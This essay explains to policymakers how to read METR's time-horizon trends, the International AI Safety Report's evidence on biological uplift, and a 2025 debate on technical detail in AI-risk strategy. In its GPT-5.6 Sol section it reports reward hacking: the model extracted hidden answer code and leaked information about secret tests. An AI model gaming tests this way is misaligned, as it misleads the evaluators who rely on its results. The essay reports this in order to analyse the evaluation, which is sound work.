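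The success rate matters about as much as the starting year. The 80% horizon needs about eight and a half doublings to grow from 27 minutes to 167 hours. At the middle rate, it reaches 167 hours in December 2028, 15 months later than the 50% horizon.

It isn't obvious which starting year is right. A short window is better if something about AI development changed in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can shift the trend. Developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning around then. If that caused the faster growth, progress may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute and they can't expand it as quickly. Analysts can't settle this by fitting curves, so they have to use their judgment.

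In the November 2026 column, all three trends predicted horizons above 16 hours, but METR says that measurements in that range are unreliable with its January tasks. So after a year of further progress, the test could not reliably show which trend was right.

### How forecasters use the trend

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) used the time horizon's doubling time to revise his expectations about AGI. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen some reason to expect an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell well short. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

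Five months later, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast looked much too low. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

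The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario about very rapid AI progress, builds detailed forecasts partly on METR's data. It has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). Its model allows for the possibility that each doubling might be easier or harder than the one before, rather than simply continuing the trend. There is a reasonable argument that doublings will eventually get faster. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling would never reach.

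Small changes in this assumption make a large difference. Ten doublings would raise a 320-minute horizon to almost three working years. They would take 3.6 years if every doubling took 131 days, 2.3 years if each took 10% less time than the last, and 5.7 years if each took 10% more. METR notes in its list of limitations that this one parameter can move AI Futures' date for the first fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Little data is available for choosing its value, so a policymaker who adopts the forecast mostly adopts its authors' judgement about the parameter.

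It's also hard to know whether two doublings represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had one of about 40, so much of the growth between them fell in the easy range. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI ability has this defect. Nobody has a scale on which one more unit is always the same amount of ability, the way one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming.

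### How uncertain is a single horizon?

METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author who listed the limitations had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The intervals have grown because leading models now pass most of the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The human times for most of the longer tasks are also estimated rather than measured. METR found that 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

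METR's March post shows how much its analysts' choices matter for Opus 4.6:

| How METR analysed Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

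The second row is correct, even though a better record on easy tasks produces a lower score. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. For a strong model, this moves the point where the curve crosses 50% further to the right.

Another worry is that a developer could train its model on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is especially good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of these tasks involve. If so, the result reflects real ability, but a handful of tasks still added nearly five hours to the horizon. METR also warns that the adjustments for errors in human times are very uncertain and shouldn't be relied on much.

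The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), written by someone outside METR, re-ran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. This would not hold if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

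ErnestScribbler could do this because METR publishes its data and code, and AI wrote practically all of the new code. Such re-analysis used to require contributory expertise. An analyst with good questions and an AI assistant may now be able to do some of it, though they would still need to recognise a wrong answer.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. This is reward hacking, and it left METR with three possible results, which Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

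- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The largest figure is 24 times the smallest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. That is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4.5's time horizon and a working month. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

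Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model will do. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had been unable to cheat. Under the rule that gives the highest figure, 270 hours, a task counts as done even if the model found the answer without doing the work. A reader who saw only that figure would have concluded almost the opposite of what METR did, which was that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research.

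Before calling METR's results independent, an analyst should also know how the companies were involved in publishing them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) drafted its summary, Anthropic could suggest edits, and METR approved the final text. Neither arrangement shows that a company changed a finding.

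### What the critics dispute

Witkin argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are artificial and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler's results weaken the complaint about the group as it applies to the trend. The complaint about artificial tasks is harder to answer, because METR itself found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

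The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm that followed METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. He wrote that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart about software doesn't measure general intelligence. METR agrees with both points. But it can't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get the answer from this chart.

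Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap may come from how task length is measured, since an expert can do some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, the estimates would still be three or four times longer.

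Here too, the choice of success rate affects how capable AI seems. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. So OpenAI's 50% horizon for its own research may be two or three hours, even though its 80% horizon is only minutes. Naam is probably right that the benchmark overstates what AI can do in real jobs, but AI is also improving quickly on real tasks, so his data don't support ignoring the trend.

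METR responded to some of these problems in November 2026 with an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

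### What to state and what to ask

A specialist can fit the most important conditions into a few sentences. For Opus 4.5, they might write: "On self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, the model has about an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled newcomer five hours. The true figure could be from two to 20 hours. The model's chance rises to 80% only on tasks that take that person under half an hour." If the specialist adds a doubling time, they should name the years it covers and give the result for at least one other period. They should also say how they scored cheating and whether the developer reviewed the text.

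An analyst who receives only the headline can ask for the rest:

- Whose working time do the hours measure, and how similar are the tasks to the ones I care about?
- What success rate does the figure use, and would anyone notice the failures?
- How many tasks were about as long as the reported horizon, and did people actually do them?
- Which reasonable choice of method would change the result most, and by how much?

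None of these questions requires the analyst to fit a curve, but the last is hard to ask well without some interactional expertise. Someone who had never heard of reward hacking probably wouldn't ask how METR scored it.

An official deciding whether a hospital can use AI-written software without human review needs failure rates for that kind of software, and METR's doubling time won't help her. An official deciding how quickly to draft a law on automated AI research needs the trend in METR's time horizon. If the law would take a year to pass, it would be too late for a month-long horizon reached in February 2027 but in time for one reached in July 2028. She should probably ask what the government could do sooner, since METR's data can't rule out the earlier date.

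## Reporting to governments: the International AI Safety Report and the evidence on biological risk

An official who wants to question a chart like METR's needs time, some technical knowledge and a specialist willing to answer. Governments have tried to spare officials some of this work by asking scientists to summarise the evidence for all of them. The main result is the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks.

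### Who writes the Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to develop the Report. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and put the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in early February 2026.

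A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had an official on the panel for the 2024 interim report but is not among the 29 countries listed in 2026.

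Panel members comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to change. Members are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings at home, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page. Ireland's nominee told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he worked as a conduit for the country's AI experts. This role resembles that of the go-between whom Collins and Evans recommended when two groups can't follow each other's reasoning.

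The UK Government said that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. But AI companies review drafts, and reviewers of the second edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The claim of independence is therefore best read as meaning that no company or government had a veto.

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules on disagreement. The writers should say where experts agree, and where and why they don't. Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, introduced by Bengio (2024), has a page headed "Differing views". The second edition's table of contents lists no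 such page, so an official would have to look through the footnotes for any dissent.

The same rules forbid policy recommendations, probably because governments as different as those of China, Saudi Arabia and Britain can all nominate reviewers if nobody asks them to endorse a policy. The report does describe the "evidence dilemma" that officials face. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

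A summary of evidence on safeguards can easily read as a recommendation. The executive summary argues that several layers of safeguards work better than one, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* presents this as advice. Choosing what to cover also takes strategic judgement. The second edition drops the first's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

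### Who can judge whether AI helps novices

The section on biological risk covers, among other things, whether AI could help people with little training make a biological weapon. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra help a model gives compared with something like an internet search. No single group of experts can say how important uplift is.

| Group | What they can judge | What they need from others |
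|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators | What a model can answer, and whether removing safeguards or asking more skilfully changes this | Whether a correct answer solves the hard part of the work |
| Biologists | How closely a test resembles real work, and how much practical skill it leaves out | Who would attempt an attack, and how good the next models will be |
| Security analysts | Who has the motive, money and contacts, and what might stop them | Whether the model's advice is any good |

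Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. An evaluator can confirm the 94% figure, but a biologist has to judge how much good written advice would help a beginner. A security analyst may worry more about AI helping trained people work faster. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether AI helps beginners or trained people more, and that governments often keep relevant information secret.

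Some of the disagreement comes from questions outside biology. The interim report attributed differing views on AI's risks to differing expectations about how society will respond to them, how well that response will work, and how fast AI will improve.

### How the wording changed

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that one major AI company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". In October, the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) said that AI could "soon" help people develop biological weapons, although the evidence was "limited and contested".

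By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". Anthropic had found that its models gave substantial help with tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used older models. Bengio and colleagues added that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund another study and had not yet reported the results.

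The International AI Safety Report also states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without definite evidence that it had reached the relevant threshold, but a hurried reader could take the report to mean that tests had found the danger. The executive summary includes the companies' inability to rule out the danger but not the mixed results on uplift, which appear only in the full section. A minister who reads only the summary gets a more worrying account than an adviser who reads the whole section.

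### The trial of February 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came out about two weeks after the Report's second edition. It is probably the missing study, since the Frontier Model Forum was one of its funders. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had informally reviewed the Report, but the trial came too late to be included because the Report covers only evidence published before December 2025.

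The trial enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of more dangerous work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The scorers did not know who had used AI.

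The main question was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks. Four of those with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%).

Reporting this as proof that AI doesn't help would be wrong. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

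The researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. This analysis uses more of the data, but they designed it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four.

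A ratio is also hard to interpret without the rate it multiplies. For the core sequence, the combined analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish with the internet only, a ratio of 1.32 means that about 87 would finish with AI, and 2.35 means about 155. An evaluator can help narrow that range, but only a security analyst can say whether any of the extra people would want to do harm.

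Specialists expected much larger numbers. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would finish with only the internet and 40.4% with AI. A separate group of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated what beginners could do without AI and how much AI would add. This is a reason for caution when an expert judges from experience how close novices are to a dangerous skill.

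In another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies' results are compatible despite seeming opposed, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. But an official who saw only one of the papers would be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it was.

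The word "mixed" has therefore held up well. The same section of the Report also says that studies and benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies should confirm this. That sentence looks weaker now, because the larger study found that the average benefit was probably modest and, for the models it used, unlikely to exceed a factor of about 2.6.

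### Why the result says little about later models

The trial ended in August 2025, and the models have changed a lot since. The time horizons of leading models have grown several times over since GPT-5, which came out during the trial. Those time horizons are measured on software tasks and can't be converted into an estimate for biology, but models have probably improved at biology too.

People may also get better at using the models. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and those who used it more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and note that better software built around a model could make it more useful to beginners. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory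 and did not have to obtain their own materials.

Anthropic's view of its own models had become more worrying by June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing a product that it sells. Its warning also concerns people with money and support, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a trial of undergraduates working alone.

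In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries had discussed at a meeting in May. Bengio and several of the Report's writers also worked on it, but its tone on biology is much more urgent than the Report's. It warns that "a major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years", because several developers no longer rule out a high risk of misuse and others are about to release similar models whose parameters anyone can download, which makes the safeguards easy to remove. Both are good reasons for concern, but the warning's wording is so loose that hardly anything could prove it wrong, and an official can't tell from it whether to act this month or next year.

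### Dobbe's objection

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first edition for treating safety mainly as a problem to solve with technical fixes to AI models. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from equipment, people, management and law together. On this view, tests of a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. A model might refuse nearly every dangerous request and still contribute to a disaster if its developer ignores warnings from staff, or if a supplier sells dangerous material without checking the buyer.

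Dobbe acknowledges that the first edition defines system safety to include organisational structures and human factors, and that it discusses how competition leads companies to neglect risk. He complains that this insight is missing from the executive summary, which matters if officials read only the summary.

The second edition addresses some of this. Its executive summary says that developers have reasons to keep important information secret and that the pace of development can push them to prioritise speed. The biology section is not purely technical, since it covers measures well outside the model, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance and faster vaccine development. But it says little about whether the organisations involved work as intended, for example whether a company's safety staff can delay a release, or who makes sure that DNA suppliers carry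 out their checks.

Dobbe also complained that the first edition did not explain how the writers chose which risks to include. The second edition, which Dobbe and others informally reviewed, does explain its choice, but it drops bias and environmental damage and so moves further from the broad view of AI's harms that he favours.

The Singapore Consensus, written by people who mostly work on technical safety, gives him some support. It notes that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods" and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. If this is right, better tests would not have prevented those incidents. But studying organisations can't show how much a model helps a novice, so governments also need trials like Hong's.

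### Writing for people who will not read the study

The clearest advice on presenting safety evidence to non-specialists comes from research on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the executives who decide whether to release a model may have limited technical background. It recommends using pictures rather than text, where possible, to show these readers how confident to be. Officials often have limited technical background too, since, as Hooker warned, governments are badly short of technical staff. A diagram could show them each step of an argument and how well researchers have tested it. But a simple chart can hide the conditions behind a number, as METR's did for many readers.

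Readers without technical training may also not realise how quickly doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues looked at part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to be right. If each is independent and has a probability p of being right, the probability that all seven are right is

p⁷

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in each of the seven components, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If each component were only 95% certain, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. An official who hears that every step in an argument is "very likely" may therefore trust the conclusion far too much.

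Barrett and colleagues also distinguish how strong a claim is from how confident someone can be in it. "AI doesn't help novices" is a strong claim, and the February trial gives little reason to believe it. "Mid-2025 models probably didn't make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task" is weaker but much better supported. A minister may need only the second sentence and a warning that newer models could be different. The ministry's scientists also need to know that only nine people finished the core sequence, so they can judge how easily another trial could come out differently.

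The Singapore Consensus has a separate note meant to adapt its technical material for policymakers. The note sorts the research priorities by policy area, begins each with what is at stake, and explains terms such as "uplift studies" where they come up. On biology, it recommends more uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

Scientists can't set those thresholds alone. If a future trial found that AI doubled the number of novices who succeeded, someone would have to decide whether that was too many, and how much inconvenience to honest researchers to accept in order to reduce the number. The Singapore Consensus leaves policy research out of its scope, and the Report makes no recommendations, so an official who reads both has to look elsewhere for this judgement.

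### What reaches the official

The Report is good at giving many governments the same starting point, including which findings are disputed and which studies nobody has done. An official who read the biology section in February 2026 would have known that the evidence was mixed, that earlier trials were too small and that a larger one was on its way, which few officials could have worked out for themselves.

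Qualifications like these are easily lost when other people pass the findings on. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, cited the first edition and then claimed a "broad consensus" that future models are highly likely to give significant help to users with average expertise, including in creating new pathogens. It did not attribute this consensus to the Report, but a reader would probably assume that it came from there. The first edition recorded that experts interpret the evidence on such risks differently, with some expecting large-scale harm within a few years and others thinking it decades away.

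The Report also lags behind the technology. Updates like the one in October 2025 help, and the United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which plans shorter briefs between its main assessments. But a trial still takes months to run and publish, and by then companies may have replaced the models it tested.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose an official is considering a rule that DNA suppliers must check their customers' orders. The rule would make an attack harder for trained people as well as novices, with or without AI, so she can support it without knowing whether uplift is 1.4 or 2.6. If she is instead deciding whether to block a new model, she needs a recent estimate for that model and a view on how much uplift is too much. The Report can't provide either, so she would need a specialist who has tested the model and an analyst who can help her set that limit.

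## The 2025 dispute over whether technical detail improves or blocks strategic argument

An official who consults both a specialist and an analyst may find that they disagree about which technical details matter. People who work on AI risk argued about this in August 2025, after Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), which discusses how an audience affects a speaker's thinking. He called himself a "moderate", meaning someone who looks for safety measures that place little burden on AI companies and tries to get the companies to adopt them. He used "radicals" for people who campaign for burdensome restrictions on AI development, such as a pause.

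### What an informed audience does for a speaker

Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade staff at AI companies. They know how the models work and what goes on inside their companies, so they notice if he bluffs and think less of him. If he proposes that a second model should check every program an AI agent writes before it runs, the engineers will ask how long the check takes and how often it raises a false alarm. If he can't answer, he has to find out. He also asks for specific things and can see whether anyone does them, which gives him some of the feedback that strategists usually lack.

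People campaigning for radical policies mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and are hard to interest. A campaigner who gets a detail wrong in front of them usually faces no consequences, and may lose their attention by adding careful qualifications. Shlegeris thought these incentives had a large effect, and that such campaigners often seemed sloppy and out of touch.

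He qualified the argument heavily. He had no settled overall view, and called his two categories "probably kind of dumb/misleading". He agreed that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and thought working inside one was even riskier for a person's judgement. He didn't claim that better habits of thought made the moderates' strategy right. He supported many radical projects and said he worked as a moderate mostly because it suited him. He later told readers he had written the essay in about 20 minutes and should have spent longer on it.

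Several replies questioned how much an informed audience helps. One commenter pointed out that physicists have most of the same advantages, but that this doesn't make physics the right thing to work on. Finding a cheap measure that a company might adopt is easier than working out how governments should control AI, so the moderates may think more clearly partly because they have chosen easier questions.

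Another commenter noted that company staff check an argument against their own view of reality. They will catch a mistake about training costs, but they may not challenge an assumption that everyone at the company shares, such as that it has to keep up with its rivals. Someone who spends years persuading them may pick up the same assumption. Staff also know much less about some subjects than others, so an engineer who can refute a claim about false alarms may accept a weak one about what a parliament will do.

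A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI objected to how radicals had been described. The group had recently campaigned over specific testing commitments that it said Google DeepMind had broken, so at least some radicals care about details.

### How a specialist and an analyst reach an impasse

The most direct challenge to Shlegeris came from a commenter who thought that an informed audience can demand too much rigour. The commenter described a pattern that runs roughly like this:

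1. An analyst makes a large claim that nobody can yet prove in detail, such as that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. No such system exists to experiment on, and there is no good theory of how one would behave.
2. A specialist, who is used to narrower claims with firmer support, finds a detail in the argument that is wrong or unjustified.
3. The analyst thinks the detail makes no difference to the conclusion, and doesn't try to fix it, because getting every detail right might take ten years.
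4. The specialist decides that the analyst doesn't know the subject, stops listening and goes back to narrower questions.
5. Nobody deals with the large claim.

For example, an analyst might tell a company's engineers that AI agents can already work alone for five hours, so the company should prepare for AI that does its own research. An engineer might correctly point out that METR's figure measures how long the tasks take humans. But the case for preparing depends mainly on how fast the figure is growing, which the correction doesn't change.

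The specialist's reaction is partly reasonable. He can't check the claim about extinction, so he checks the parts he understands and treats them as a sample of the rest, much as Goldman's novice judges an expert by indirect signs. But he gives one error too much weight. Suppose careful analysts get some detail wrong in 30% of their talks and careless ones in 60%. If the specialist starts with even odds that an analyst is careful, an error in one talk should lower those odds to 1 to 2. He then has reason to check more of the argument, but little reason to drop the question.

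A specialist can also win an argument without being right about the conclusion. leogao describes noticing this in *leogao's Shortform*, after talking about veganism with someone who knew far more about its health effects. Rules of thumb that work well in practice can sound like fallacies when the other person knows the details better. An analyst who says that new technologies usually have unexpected dangers may have a sound reason for caution even if she can't name a specific danger in the technology being discussed.

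One commenter replied to the impasse argument that ignoring detail is "a core failure mode" of people who like abstract thinking. The commenter accepted that abstract work was useful but thought it needed experiments to keep it focused on the relevant parts of the problem, especially once people move from drawing attention to a danger to designing solutions. They quoted Richard Ngo, who had credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress but thought these were too abstract to capture the particular facts a solution would depend on. Ngo wanted people who shared the intuitions to work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

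The commenter who had described the impasse answered that there may not be time to do this before governments have to act, and that someone must decide which experiments are worth running, a decision that depends on arguments nobody has yet worked out in detail. Both sides seem right about different stages of the work. A rough argument may be enough to persuade a government to look into loss of control, but it won't be enough to write the rule that follows, as the American officials who drafted the 2022 chip controls discovered.

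### Coalitions

A commenter who had worked at OpenAI doubted that technical knowledge has much influence on decisions at the top of a company. They thought big changes usually depend on coalitions between people with different interests. In their view, a choice between two training runs can be argued on technical grounds, but a decision to replace the chief executive or rewrite the company's mission depends mostly on alliances and high-level intuitions. Decisions that can be argued on technical grounds also tend to have less lasting effects.

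A commenter with less experience of large companies suggested that details may seem unimportant only because the people in the room usually get them right, and that an executive who kept getting them wrong might soon find that they mattered. The commenter who had described the impasse thought that details and coalitions were connected, because an analyst who loses the specialists' respect loses them as allies. If so, an analyst needs enough technical knowledge to keep the specialists on her side, even when the decision rests on other grounds. None of these commenters offered cases or data, so the evidence is testimony from a few people, one of whom had seen such decisions from inside.

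### Yudkowsky's two examples

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff Shlegeris had given as an example of radicals. In his reply, he criticized two reports from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Beckstead worked. One was Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" forecast, which put the median date for AGI at about 2050. In the other, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe and, according to Yudkowsky, gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that makes and carries out plans. Yudkowsky thought both results now looked crazy, and that moderates had arrived at them because their circle rewarded reasonable-sounding beliefs.

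A commenter replied that the claim about the 80% was false, because Carlsmith's figure was the chance of *strong incentives* to build a much more specific kind of system. That system would outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what it could gain by acquiring power. The commenter would have put the chance at about 90%, later perhaps 95%, and not higher because some other design might prove more competitive by the time such systems were possible. Yudkowsky had also dated the bio anchors report to 2021, when it came out in 2020. He accepted the correction about Carlsmith, along with one from Shlegeris, and said he had been posting from his phone.

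The correction barely changes the estimated risk, because Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several steps. Replacing his 80% with certainty would raise the total only from 5% to 6.25%. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that this method tends to give totals that are much too low, a problem he calls the multiple stage fallacy. For example, six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%, but if each should have been 80%, the total is 26%. The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky agreed that Carlsmith's report had this fault and was wrong in an important way.

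But the correction matters a good deal because Yudkowsky was using the 80% as evidence about how moderates think. In 2021 it would have been bizarre to give a one-in-five chance that nobody would try to build AI agents. Giving the same chance that there would be no strong incentive to build one demanding kind of agent is a debatable judgement, defended by someone whose own estimate was only 10 or 15 percentage points away. His second example was therefore much weaker, and his case against the moderates depended mainly on bio anchors.

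Commenters also thought he had missed the essay's point, because he was criticising people for holding moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had defended a way of working. Shlegeris added that his argument hardly applied to 2020, when few people were pressing AI companies for specific changes.

### Which detail spoiled the bio anchors forecast

Cotra's forecast is a good test of whether details matter, because it contained hundreds of them and people can now see which ones were wrong. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. Then she estimated how fast developers' "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the computation developers can afford, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

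The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that one number caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast. Her method implied that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was closer to 200%. She had relied mainly on a single paper about image recognition and then adjusted its rate downwards. She had also told readers that she spent less time on this part than on any other. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant her method projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

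A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, which is about the distance Alexander has in mind. At a growth factor of g a year, it takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years

to get there. Cotra's actual model was more complicated and gave a later date, but the comparison is still useful.

| Change to the forecast | Years from 2020 to AGI |
|---|---|
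| None (3.6-fold growth) | 21.6 |
| AGI needs ten times more compute | 23.4 |
| Correct the algorithmic progress only (8.3-fold growth) | 13.1 |
| Correct all the growth figures (10.7-fold) | 11.7 |

Critics had mocked the biological comparisons, especially one based on all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, most of which took place in nematode worms. But a tenfold error there moves the forecast date by less than two years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible comparison barely changes the forecast. When John Crox put recent data into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

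A specialist who objected to the figure for algorithmic progress in 2020 would therefore have been right to insist. One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, noticed that little evidence supported the figure, but mentioned this almost in passing.

Yudkowsky's position has held up fairly well. In 2021 he declined to name a year but wrote that his own behaviour implied a median "well before 2050", partly because he expected researchers to find new methods sooner than Cotra's forecast allowed. Alexander thinks the dates moved mainly because existing methods improved faster, but a reply, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, argues that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay thought the gap between the two forecasts was small, since if Yudkowsky's median was about 2040, he gave a 50% chance by then and Cotra gave about 25%.

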